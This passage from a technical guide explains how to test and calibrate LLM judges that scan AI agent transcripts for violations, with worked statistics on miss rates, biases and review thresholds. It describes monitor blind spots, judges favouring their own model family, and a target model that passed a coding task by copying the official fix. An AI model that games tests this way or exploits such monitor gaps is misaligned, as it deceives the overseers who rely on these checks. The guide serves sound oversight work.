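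The paper also gives the number of misses as 26. That is 9.6% of all 270 responses, including those that contained no violation. The miss rate among violations has to be higher, and the other figures are enough to work it out. The false positive rate uses the same denominator, so there were 10 false flags. If these made up 5.6% of all flags, the judge flagged about 177 responses and was right about 167:

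| | Violation | Acceptable output | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 167 | 10 | 177 |
| Not flagged | 26 | 67 | 93 |
| Total | 193 | 77 | 270 |

Any count from 167 to 170 correct flags would fit the rounded figures, but only 167 gives the reported kappa of 0.692. The judge therefore missed 26 of 193 violations, about 13%. It wrongly flagged 10 of the 77 acceptable responses, also about 13%, more than three times the reported rate.

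Said and Sani present the kappa as agreement between their two experts, but this table gives the same value for agreement between the judge and the human labels. Unless the match is a coincidence, the paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed with each other.

The judge's sensitivity and specificity, both 87%, are respectable. Its precision of 94% transfers much less well to other samples, because the requests were meant to provoke violations and 71% of this sample contained one. At a base rate of 2%, the same judge would have a precision of about 12%.

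### A test of judges on agent transcripts

The most useful validation study for this kind of tool is the one by Mohl and colleagues, because their judges read long agent transcripts. They were looking for flaws in benchmarks rather than misbehavior, so a "violation" here means that a transcript shows a faulty test. They chose four criteria:

- **Access to the answer:** the target model could find the solution without doing the task.
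- **Tool failure:** something in the test environment broke.
- **Guessing:** a model could pass by guessing.
- **Unclear answer format:** the task left out a requirement, so a correct answer could fail.

Five people labeled 770 development transcripts without seeing any judge's output. The researchers then froze the prompts and gave them to two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the test, people reviewed 742 transcripts from five benchmarks, but they could see the judges' output. The test labels were therefore not independent of the judges, and the results may make the judges look somewhat better than they are.

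The researchers also tried two ways of combining the judges. One flagged a transcript if either judge gave it a severity of 2 or more. The other averaged the two scores, rounded down, and flagged the transcript if the result was at least 2. Each cell below gives sensitivity and then specificity, in percent:

| Criterion | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Either judge flags | Rounded-down average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
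| Access to the answer | 70 / 84 | 42 / 95 | 75 / 80 | 39 / 96 |
| Tool failure | 74 / 89 | 17 / 92 | 78 / 83 | 10 / 97 |
| Guessing | 93 / 86 | 44 / 94 | 93 / 83 | 52 / 96 |
| Unclear answer format | 25 / 97 | 45 / 89 | 61 / 87 | 15 / 98 |

GPT-5.4 was far more sensitive on three criteria and less sensitive on the fourth. An average across the criteria would have hidden this.

GPT-5.4's result on answer format is also the clearest example of why high agreement is not enough. The model had an accuracy of 93% and a kappa of 0.74, the highest for that criterion, but it missed three-quarters of the violations. The researchers used a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences in score much more than small ones. On a scale from 0 to 3, a 1 in place of a 2 counts as only one-ninth of the worst possible disagreement, but with a threshold of 2, it means the judge misses a violation it should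 have flagged.

In the sample that people read, GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 format violations, or 70%. The estimate of its sensitivity fell to 25% after weighting because reviewers read a much smaller share of the unflagged transcripts. On average, each of the six misses represented about seven times as many transcripts as each violation it caught. A team that samples flagged transcripts more heavily and forgets to weight the results can overestimate sensitivity by this much.

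The value of adding a second judge depends on the criterion. Suppose the judges read 10,000 transcripts, 2% of which violate the criterion being judged. For access to the answer, flagging a transcript when either judge does would find 10 more violations than GPT-5.4 alone but raise 392 more false flags, or about 39 for each extra violation. For unclear format, it would find 32 more violations than Sonnet 4.6 alone, the better single judge there, and raise 196 more false flags, or about 6 for each extra violation. The rounded-down average cuts false flags but would miss most violations on three of the four criteria, so it is a poor choice when looking for serious failures.

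Results also varied between benchmarks. The judges flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, for access to the answer, probably because looking for hidden information is part of the task. GPT-5.4 mistook a harmless customer service conversation for a leak. The development set contained no such conversations, but Sonnet 4.6, with the same prompt, did not have this problem. Developers should break down sensitivity and specificity by type of task as well as by criterion, even though each group will be small.

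The judges were still useful for finding problems. In one coding task, they detected that the target model had copied the official fix, comments included, from the project's history. People confirmed clear flaws in CORE-Bench and in SWE-Bench-Verified, the source of the coding task. According to the researchers, some of the flaws they verified would have been hard to find by reading transcripts at random.

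### How many transcripts to label

Mohl and colleagues give sample sizes for three different purposes. The first is to show that violations are not common. If people confirm every flag and find no violations in n transcripts, developers can rule out a violation rate of p or more with 95% confidence when:

(1 − p × sensitivity)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Ruling out a rate of 5% requires about 75 transcripts if people read them with a sensitivity of 80%, or about 120 if a judge reads them with a sensitivity of 50%. A limit of 5% may be acceptable for flaws in a benchmark, but it is far too high for dangerous behavior. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with a sensitivity of 80% would take about 3,700 transcripts.

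The second purpose is to estimate the violation rate. About 200 transcripts give an estimate within 5 percentage points if the true rate is below 10%.

Sensitivity is the hardest measure to estimate, because only confirmed violations count toward it. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100, enough to estimate a true sensitivity of 85% to within roughly 8.5 points. At a base rate of 2%, finding 100 by random sampling would mean reading about 5,000 transcripts. Even with their targeted sampling, the researchers did not reach 100 for any criterion. They had only ten confirmed tool failures, so the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's sensitivity of 74% ran from 42% to 100%.

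Selecting outputs more carefully can reduce the number that experts need to label. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) draw 20 random subsets and choose the one on which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. Experts then label only that subset. To estimate how closely the judge's ratings track human ratings, the method needed about a third fewer labels than random selection for the same accuracy. The researchers didn't test it for estimating the judge's sensitivity to rare violations.

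### Systematic errors

A mistake that always favors the same kind of output does not cancel out in an average, and it can make one target model look safer than another.

Order bias is the best-known example. Norman and colleagues measured how far a judge's choices between two answers departed from an even split between first and second place, and found departures ranging from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had large order biases even though they gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test. An evaluator can therefore detect this bias by swapping the answers, but not by running the judge twice in the same order.

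*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no order bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the test gave the judges two identical answers and let them call a tie, which is probably much easier than choosing between different answers. Order bias between answers can't arise when a judge scores one transcript at a time, but it matters when developers compare two versions of a model.

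The evidence on length is less settled. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, with every judge below 0.011. Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length without improving them. The share of cases in which a judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one, ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik's test better shows whether padding can influence a judge, because the content stayed the same, although it used only 50 pairs.

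Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's study. On the same measure, the preference for formatted text, with headings and lists, over plain prose with the same content ranged from +0.10 to +0.76. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Developers can check their own judge by stripping the formatting from some labeled transcripts and counting how many verdicts change.

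Soumik also tested remedies. The best one swapped the order of the answers, gave the judge a rubric and asked it to reason step by step. Agreement with people rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance.

Judges may also favor their own outputs. Philipp and colleagues compared each judge's ratings of its own answers with the ratings that judges from other model families gave the same answers. Four of the five judges passed their own answers more often than the other judges did, by 8 to 16 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B passed its own less often. In five of six comparisons, judges also favored answers from a related model. The calculation doesn't subtract a judge's general leniency, so part of the gap may come from judges that rate all answers leniently.

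Said and Sani found a similar pattern in a second check of 150 responses. Their Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses as safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% as safe. The two judges gave the same rate for Claude 4.5 Opus. If the sample was split evenly among the three target models, the gap is only four responses, which is suggestive at best. Still, choosing a judge from a different model family is an easy precaution. Measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each target model is a stronger one.

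Earlier scores can also influence a judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by having them rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a randomly chosen low earlier score. Seven of the eight models then gave lower ratings. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings fell the most, by 0.71 points, which reduced the share of texts that passed by 22 percentage points.

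The problem also affected a classification task with company data and human labels. A wrong earlier label prevented 48% of error corrections and turned 10% of correct judgments into wrong ones. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor telling the judge to ignore the earlier information reduced the overall effect. The safest remedy is to keep earlier verdicts out of the prompt, especially when a second judge is meant to give an independent opinion. The original test score that CAISI gives its judges might have a similar effect, though Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test such scores.

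### When the experts disagree

Disagreement among human labelers limits how often a judge can agree with them. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) had pairs of students with a background in AI label 160 agent transcripts as safe or unsafe without seeing the judge's verdicts. The two students labeling each transcript agreed on 128 of them, or 80%. The judge matched 78.1% of the individual labels, which looks almost as good as a person.

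On the 32 disputed transcripts, the judge had to match exactly one of the two students, so even a perfect match on all the others would have given it a score of only 90%. On the 128 transcripts where the students agreed, it matched them 85.2% of the time. The 19 where it disagreed with both students are the most useful to study, because two people had independently reached the same verdict. The students may still have been wrong, particularly as they were not safety experts.

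Judges and people also need to be scored against the same reference. In the German study, pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.61, while the best judge scored 0.69 against the majority of all ten. A majority is more stable than one person's opinion, so the judge's higher score doesn't mean that it was better than a physician. When Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, the average kappa was 0.71, so the best judge was about as close to the consensus as a typical physician.

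Agreement on the same output can vary a lot between criteria. On a related measure, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the physicians' agreement was 0.60 on whether an answer was correct and 0.21 on how difficult the question was. Tuning a judge to match the difficulty ratings would be a waste of time, because the physicians agreed too little to provide a standard. Developers should rewrite such a criterion or have someone decide what it means.

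Some apparent errors by the judge are differences in strictness. In the study by Mohl and colleagues, people usually gave ambiguous cases a 1, while the judges often scored them higher. Other apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, since people can miss things in a long transcript. An expert can reasonably recheck cases where the judge and the label differ, but if the expert rechecks only those, every correction will raise the judge's score. The expert should also recheck some cases where they agree, without knowing which are which.

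### When to test again

Test results apply to one judge, one rubric and the kinds of transcript in the test set. The work needed after a change depends on what changed:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New judge model, prompt wording or settings | Run the new judge on the existing labeled transcripts |
| New meaning for a criterion | Have experts relabel the transcripts for that criterion, then run the judge |
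| New target model or type of task | Have experts label a sample of the new transcripts |

The last case is easy to overlook because the judge has not changed. A new target model may write longer answers, use more formatting or fail in ways that don't appear in the old transcripts.

Challen and Zilles write that "every prompt or model change re-norms the examiner." They changed a rule that was meant to affect only when their examiner stopped asking questions, but the change also shifted the grades of weaker students. They caught this before releasing the new version because they tested it on conversations with simulated students whose correct grades they knew.

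A fixed set of tests will still miss problems nobody thought to include. One examiner passed all 619 automated checks but gave the top grade to 20 of 40 real attempts. When another model regraded the complete transcripts, it gave the top grade to only two. The examiner's own model was also stricter when it regraded complete transcripts, so the difference came mainly from grading turn by turn during the conversation. Developers who start splitting long transcripts into pieces for the judge should therefore treat the judge as a new one.

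Challen and Zilles then added a simulated student who knew everything but revealed only one fact per question. Under the rubric, this student should have received at most the second-highest grade, but the examiner gave it the highest. Developers can extend their own test set the same way, by adding each new kind of mistake they find in a real run.

Some verdicts will change when the same judge scores the same outputs again. When Mohl and colleagues ran the same GPT-5.4 judge repeatedly, the weighted kappa between its runs was 0.74. Developers should run the old judge twice before comparing it with a new one, so that they don't mistake this variation for an effect of the change.

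## Deciding when the judge's verdict can stand

Testing against expert labels shows how often a judge is wrong on average. During a release run, the tool also has to decide, for each transcript, whether to let the verdict stand or pass the case to a person. It needs a score for how certain the judge is and a threshold for accepting a verdict. (Some transcripts need a human reader because of what is at stake, however certain the judge is. The next section covers those.)

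### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right, so that 70% of the verdicts with 70% confidence are correct. It discriminates if wrong verdicts receive lower confidence than correct ones.

A confidence score can be well calibrated without distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones, or the reverse. If a judge is right 85% of the time and reports 85% confidence on every transcript, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which verdicts are wrong. A judge that reports 99% whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong is badly calibrated, because its verdicts with 95% confidence are never correct, but flagging every verdict below 97% would catch all its errors.

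Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group verdicts by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps, so a score of 0 is perfect. They usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

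Discrimination matters more than calibration for deciding which verdicts to accept. Developers can correct poor calibration with labeled cases, which show how often the judge is right at each confidence level. But they can't set a useful threshold if the judge gives errors and correct verdicts the same confidence scores.

### Asking the judge and reading its probabilities

The easiest way to measure a judge's confidence is to ask it for a number, as CAISI does with its scale from 1 to 10. The number is often too high. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Larger models can also be overconfident on hard material. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), Li, Miao and colleagues asked judges to find invented facts in general prose without giving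 them a reference text. GPT-5.4's average confidence was 96%, but it matched the human labels on 56% of the cases, barely better than chance.

Giving the judge an "abstain" option doesn't solve this. In the German medical study, Philipp and colleagues told physicians and judges to abstain when they lacked the expertise to grade an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on no more than 0.51% of all answers, and two of the strongest never did. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on the rubric's "cannot tell" option to show when a judge is unsure.

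A second measure comes from inside the model. A language model assigns a probability to every word fragment it could write next, so if the verdict is a single word, developers can read off the probability p that the judge gave to "violation". They can convert this to entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

entropy = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, entropy is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.33 when p is 0.9 and 0.06 when p is 0.99. With only two possible verdicts, entropy ranks cases in the same order as the probability of the chosen verdict.

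However, token probabilities are often unavailable or uninformative. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, Anthropic did not provide them for any Claude model, and OpenAI hid them whenever its models reasoned before answering. When GPT-4.1-mini answered in a fixed JSON format, at least 99.4% of its verdict probabilities were above 0.999. On three open Qwen models, the probabilities tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for correct ones.

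The saturation probably occurs because an explanation written before the verdict, as the previous sections recommend, nearly settles what the verdict will be. Developers could ask for the verdict first to get more informative probabilities, but they would lose the benefit of having the judge reason before it decides.

Developers should record which measure a threshold uses. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

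### Repeating the judgment

Developers can also run the judge several times and measure how often it gives the same verdict. This works with any model, but it multiplies the cost and detects only errors that vary from run to run. A judge that applies the refund policy incorrectly may well do so every time.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, shows how large the gap can be. Two small judges running on local hardware scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and nine people scored the same answers:

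| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score above the human average | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The human raters agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967, so disagreement among them cannot explain the judges' low correlations with human scores. The more consistent judge was also further from the human scores. The two judges correlated better with each other (0.531) than either did with people, so a second judge's agreement would have been falsely reassuring.

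The answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, and both judges are old and small, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models. But no number of repetitions would have revealed that LLaMA-3-8B was scoring 23 points too high. Changing the input is a better test than repeating it. Li and colleagues studied JEV, a service that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. It changed no verdicts in 96 repeated requests but changed four of 48 when the researchers reworded the rubric.

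### Simulated annotators

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) measures a judge's confidence by varying its prompt to imitate a panel of people who may disagree, a method called simulated annotators. In the main version, the researchers give the judge up to five examples of one person's past decisions and have it predict that person's verdict on a new case. They repeat this with examples from up to five people and average the probabilities for each verdict. The highest average is the confidence, so it falls when the simulated people disagree.

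They compared this with token probabilities and stated confidence on pairs of chatbot answers:

| Judge | Measure | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 |
| Mistral-7B | Stated confidence | 0.414 | 0.490 |
| Mistral-7B | Token probability | 0.374 | 0.457 |
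| Mistral-7B | Simulated annotators | 0.075 | 0.632 |

Simulated annotators clearly did best on both properties, although an AUROC of 0.723 still means that many wrong verdicts receive high confidence. Much of the gain on this dataset seems to come from varying the examples rather than from imitating real people. When Jung and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the same examples with random labels, it still had a calibration error of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.705. Real labels made more of a difference on a second dataset, of summaries.

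The method is also hard to apply to agent transcripts. Twenty-five examples of short answers fit easily into a few prompts, but including 25 transcripts of dozens of pages each would be very expensive. Developers could use short excerpts with an expert's critique instead, though Jung and colleagues did not test this.

An alternative that takes less computation is to check whether the judge's explanation supports its verdict. Qi and colleagues have the judge list the factual claims in an output and check each against a source document. A program then measures how many of the judge's steps agree with its verdict, how evenly the claims split between supported and unsupported, and how many of the judge's quotations appear in the source. A simple statistical model, fitted to labeled cases, combines these measurements into a confidence score without another call to the judge. On three public datasets,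 the score's AUROC was 0.72 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.52 for token probabilities.

On three of an employer's rubrics for factual accuracy and relevance, the score flagged 18% to 23% of verdicts for human review, and these included 71% to 88% of the judge's errors. The score did worse than chance on a rubric about overpromising, probably because there was little evidence to check. The method would therefore suit a criterion such as "the agent does not invent policy" better than one such as "the agent does not pressure the customer".

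### Setting the threshold

Whichever measure developers choose, they need labeled cases to decide how much certainty is enough. These form the calibration set, which experts label and developers hold out from all earlier work on the judge. Suppose the set contains 300 transcripts, and the developers want to be 95% confident that at most 5% of the accepted verdicts are wrong. They proceed as follows:

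1. Run the frozen judge on the calibration set and record each verdict and its uncertainty.
2. Order the transcripts from most to least certain.
3. At each candidate threshold, count the verdicts the tool would accept (m) and the errors among them (w).
4. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate.
5. Choose the threshold that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the bound within the limit.

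The fourth step is necessary because a small sample can contain few errors by luck. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the highest true error rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing w or fewer errors in m cases. Statistics software computes it with the inverse of the beta distribution:

upper bound = BetaInv(0.95; w + 1, m − w)

If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 59 correct verdicts in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. For 58 it would be 5.1%, which is just too high for 95% confidence. The tool therefore needs at least 59 accepted cases without an error to bound the rate at 5%. With two errors in 100 cases, the observed rate is 2% but the upper bound is about 6.2%, so this threshold would fail.

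For the 300 transcripts, the results might look like this, with uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Accept if uncertainty is at most | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 59 | 0 | 0.0% | 4.95% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.3 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| 0.4 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| 0.6 | 250 | 12 | 4.8% | 7.7% |
| 1.0 | 300 | 30 | 10.0% | 13.3% |

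The developers should choose 0.3, which gives coverage of about 50%. If they relied on the observed error rate, they would choose 0.6, where the true error rate could be as high as 7.7%.

Li and colleagues measured how much this caution helps. They let JEV decide the cases where it was confident and sent the rest to GPT-6, a much more expensive judge. When they set the confidence threshold using only the observed result on about 100 labeled cases, the combination had roughly a 45% risk of being more than two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 alone. A similar rule based on a pessimistic bound cut the risk to about 5%.

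### Why searching for a threshold needs a correction

The 95% confidence applies to a threshold that developers chose before they saw the errors. If they compute bounds for many thresholds and keep the one with the highest coverage, they favor thresholds that happened to show few errors on this calibration set.

Suppose 20 thresholds all have true error rates just above the limit. Each has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. But neighboring thresholds accept mostly the same cases, so the chance is lower, though it can still be well above 5%.

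Jung and colleagues avoid the problem by testing thresholds in a fixed order. They start with the strictest, loosen it step by step and stop at the first failure. They can end up with a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit only if the first such threshold they test passes by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5%. In the table above, the developers would stop at 0.4 and use 0.3. The strictest threshold must accept at least 59 cases, because with fewer it would fail even if the judge made no errors, and testing would end there.

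Developers can also demand more confidence at each threshold. With ten thresholds, they can allow each a 0.5% chance of passing wrongly, which keeps the total at 5%. They would then need 104 accepted cases without an error instead of 59. This is practical for a short list fixed in advance, but it requires many more cases when a program searches every possible threshold.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows how much correcting for a search over many thresholds can reduce coverage. The method uses two thresholds, and because the pairs have no natural order from strict to loose, it searches all of them. With 1,000 calibration cases there can be a million pairs, and a full correction for that search would require 328 accepted cases without an error to meet a 5% error limit. In tests with a 20% limit, the correction reduced coverage from 100% to 93% on an easy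 set of questions and from 82% to 5% on a hard one.

Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is far too strict because neighboring pairs accept nearly the same cases, and they use uncorrected thresholds for their main results. The average error rate over 100 random splits of the data stayed within the limit in every configuration. This is encouraging but doesn't establish the 95% guarantee, because many individual splits could exceed the limit even when the average doesn't. Testing a short list in a fixed order is safer for a release decision.

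### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

When one judge's confidence in a verdict is too low, the case can go to another model before it goes to a person. Jung and colleagues use three judges, ordered from cheapest to most expensive: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. If the first judge's confidence is high enough, its verdict stands. Otherwise the next judge assesses the case, and if the last judge's confidence is also too low, the system abstains.

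They calibrate each judge only on the cases that earlier judges passed on, because those are the cases it will receive. They also divide the permitted chance of failure among the judges, so with a total of 10%, each of the three gets about 3.3%.

They tested the cascade on pairs of chatbot answers, with 500 calibration cases and 1,000 random splits. The goal was for at least 85% of accepted verdicts to match the human label:

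| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo, all verdicts accepted | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, confidence of at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, threshold from the observed error rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, thresholds from the upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The second row shows poor calibration, because accepting verdicts with a confidence of 85% almost never produced 85% agreement. In the third row, choosing a threshold by the observed error rate met the goal only slightly more than half the time. Only the cascade met the goal about as often as it was designed to.

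GPT-4 Turbo made only 17.5% of the accepted decisions in the cascade. But the version in the table simulated five annotators, so it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 Turbo once per case. With one simulated annotator, the cost fell to 0.66 times that baseline, and coverage fell only slightly, to 60.9%. The single-annotator version is probably the better starting point for developers who want to save money.

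The cases where the cascade abstained were also harder for people. On average, 81.5% of human annotators chose the majority answer on these cases, compared with 90.2% on the cases it decided. Sending uncertain cases to people therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable answer, a problem covered in a later section.

Li and colleagues obtained similar results with current models. On two new sets of difficult questions, JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time and GPT-6 90.2%. After the researchers chose thresholds from 100 labeled cases per set, the combination of JEV and GPT-6 matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it sent 74% of the cases to GPT-6 and so saved only a quarter of the fee.

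A second judge can correct the first only if it makes different mistakes. On JudgeBench, whose questions cover areas such as mathematics and coding, GPT-6 correctly judged 60 of the 75 questions that JEV got wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that judges' mistakes overlapped much more when they applied rubrics to essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On JEV's most confident errors, 96% of the verdicts from three other judges matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if the judges had erred independently.

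As a result, even with the best thresholds chosen in hindsight, cascades that started with JEV beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. More expensive models from the same companies did not help more. The two studies' results probably differ because of the questions they used. A stronger model can work out whether a piece of code is correct, but more reasoning won't reveal an unstated convention that human raters followed. When a criterion depends on such a convention, the developers should improve the rubric before adding another judge.

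### Judge, then search, then ask a person

More evidence can help in cases where a stronger model can't. In Badshah and colleagues' design, a judge first decides from memory whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If the judge's entropy is low enough, the verdict stands. Otherwise the system searches the web, gives the judge the top three results and has it decide again. If its entropy is then above a second threshold, the system marks the case for a person. The researchers did not test the human step.

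They used 2,000 questions from each of four public datasets, half for calibration and half for testing. A separate model produced the reference labels by comparing each answer with the known solution. The table gives the coverage for a judge with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B, at several limits on the error rate. The target models were Qwen3-8B and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B:

| Questions and target model | 5% limit | 10% limit | 15% limit | 20% limit |
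|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 21% | 78% | 98% | 100% |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-70B | 12% | 46% | 85% | 100% |
| NQ-Open, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 5% | 56% | 81% |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 5% | 23% | 51% |

Coverage depends heavily on the limit. With a 20% limit, the judge could decide at least half of the cases in every row. With a 5% limit, which many developers would still find too loose, it could decide almost none of the NQ-Open questions.

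Coverage was also lower for the stronger target model at most limits. Badshah and colleagues attribute this to its more varied answers and the greater knowledge the judge needed. Developers should expect the same problem whenever they test a new model more capable than the judge, and a limit that left little human work for the last release may then leave much more.

The second look accounted for most of the coverage. With Qwen3-8B as both judge and target, coverage on NQ-Open at the 20% limit was 7% without the second look and 82% with it. The researchers credit the web evidence, but one of their controls suggests that much of the gain on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, came from the change of prompt. Coverage there at the same limit was 5% with the first look alone, 57% with the second prompt but no search results, and 74% with the results included. Searching also made the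 judge less certain on 14% to 29% of the questions, so the second look needs its own threshold.

An agent evaluation would need different evidence. For the refund agent, the second stage could retrieve the full policy text and the log of database changes, which would settle many doubtful cases more reliably than a web search.

### The judge that always says "acceptable"

All these limits apply to the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, and a judge can meet such a limit without detecting anything. In the example of 10,000 transcripts, 200 contain a violation. Compare the judge from that example with one that calls every transcript acceptable:

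| | Judge from the example | Always "acceptable" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong verdicts | 520 | 200 |
| Error rate | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Within a 5% limit | No | Yes |
| Violations caught | 170 | 0 |

If the tool accepted every verdict, the useful judge would fail the 5% limit and the useless one would pass. The threshold-setting procedure would not reveal the problem. A calibration set of 300 random transcripts would contain about six violations, and the useless judge would miss them all. Six errors in 300 give an upper bound of 3.9% on its error rate, which is below the limit, so the tool would accept all its verdicts. The useless judge would even be perfectly calibrated if it reported 98% confidence each time.

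In the actual tool, people review every flag, so only the "acceptable" verdicts stand without review. The judge from the example gives 9,340 of these, and 30 are wrong, an error rate of 0.3%. This judge now passes the limit, but so does the useless judge. A 5% limit can't be used to tell them apart because only 2% of transcripts contain a violation.

The remedy is a second limit, on the share of violations that the tool accepts. To check it, the developers take only the calibration transcripts that contain a violation, count how many the tool would accept, and compute the same upper bound. The judge that labels every transcript acceptable fails this check because it misses every violation.

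This check is expensive because violations are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the tool misses at most 5% of violations, developers need 59 known violations with none missed. At a base rate of 2%, they would have to label about 2,950 random transcripts to find that many:

| Highest acceptable share of misses | Known violations needed, none missed | Random transcripts at a 2% base rate | Random transcripts at a 0.2% base rate |
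|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 1,450 | 14,500 |
| 5% | 59 | 2,950 | 29,500 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,950 | 149,500 |

In the example, 2,950 transcripts is more than four times the 660 that the judge flags. The developers cannot establish the 1% limit, because the whole run contains only 200 violations. A single miss would raise the number of known violations needed for the 5% limit from 59 to 93. If the developers want 95% confidence that both limits hold, they can check each with 97.5% confidence, which raises the requirement with no misses from 59 violations to 72.

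The judge from the example would not pass anyway. With a sensitivity of 85%, it would miss about nine of 59 violations, and the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 25%. The developers could lower the miss rate by accepting "acceptable" verdicts only when the judge's confidence is very high, because a violation that goes to a person is not a miss, but this would also lower coverage.

Testing the judge on planted violations or violations from earlier models takes much less labeling than using a random sample. It can quickly reveal that a judge misses obvious cases, but it doesn't support the same guarantee. The section on finding what the judge missed describes other ways to reduce the labeling.

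### When the guarantee holds

Both bounds assume that new cases resemble the calibration set, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. Badshah and colleagues state that changing the task, target model or judge breaks this assumption and requires recalibration.

A small change may do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another. It still met its goal in more than 90% of the splits, although coverage at the 85% goal fell from 63% to 55%. But both groups came from the same collection of chatbots, so a new model with new kinds of failure could be a much harder test. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, when many of the results had changed, and the average error rates stayed within the limits.

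The mix of cases in the calibration set matters too. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a threshold chosen from 96 cases, only 32 of them from JudgeBench, improved accuracy on the easier benchmark by 0.8 percentage points but lowered it by 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Confidence was also less informative when the worse answer was the more elaborately written one. Among pairs where JEV's confidence was at least 90%, its error rate was 7.9% in these cases, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. The overall error rate can therefore be within the limit even when the rate is much higher on the cases that matter most, so developers should calibrate separately for each important type of task.

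The target model in a release test is always new, so the calibration set should include its transcripts. These should also come from different tasks, since 59 transcripts from six refund cases are not 59 independent tests.

Finally, the 95% confidence applies to one criterion at a time. With 30 criteria, each with its own threshold, one or two may exceed their error limits even if the developers do everything correctly. For the few criteria that could stop a release, the developers should require more than 95% confidence. With a 5% error limit, 99% confidence requires 90 accepted cases without an error, instead of the 59 required for 95%.

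## Raising alerts and ordering the review queue

A confidence threshold sends a transcript to a person when the judge is unsure of its verdict, so it misses errors that the judge makes confidently. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared ways of choosing which of a model's answers to financial questions people should check. When people could check 20% of the answers, methods based on the uncertainty visible in the model's output found 7% to 25% of the confident errors, compared with about 20% for random selection. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, found 26% to 40%. The paper studied errors in answers rather than verdicts, but a judge's confident errors are probably no easier to find from the uncertainty in its output.

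### Other reasons to call a person

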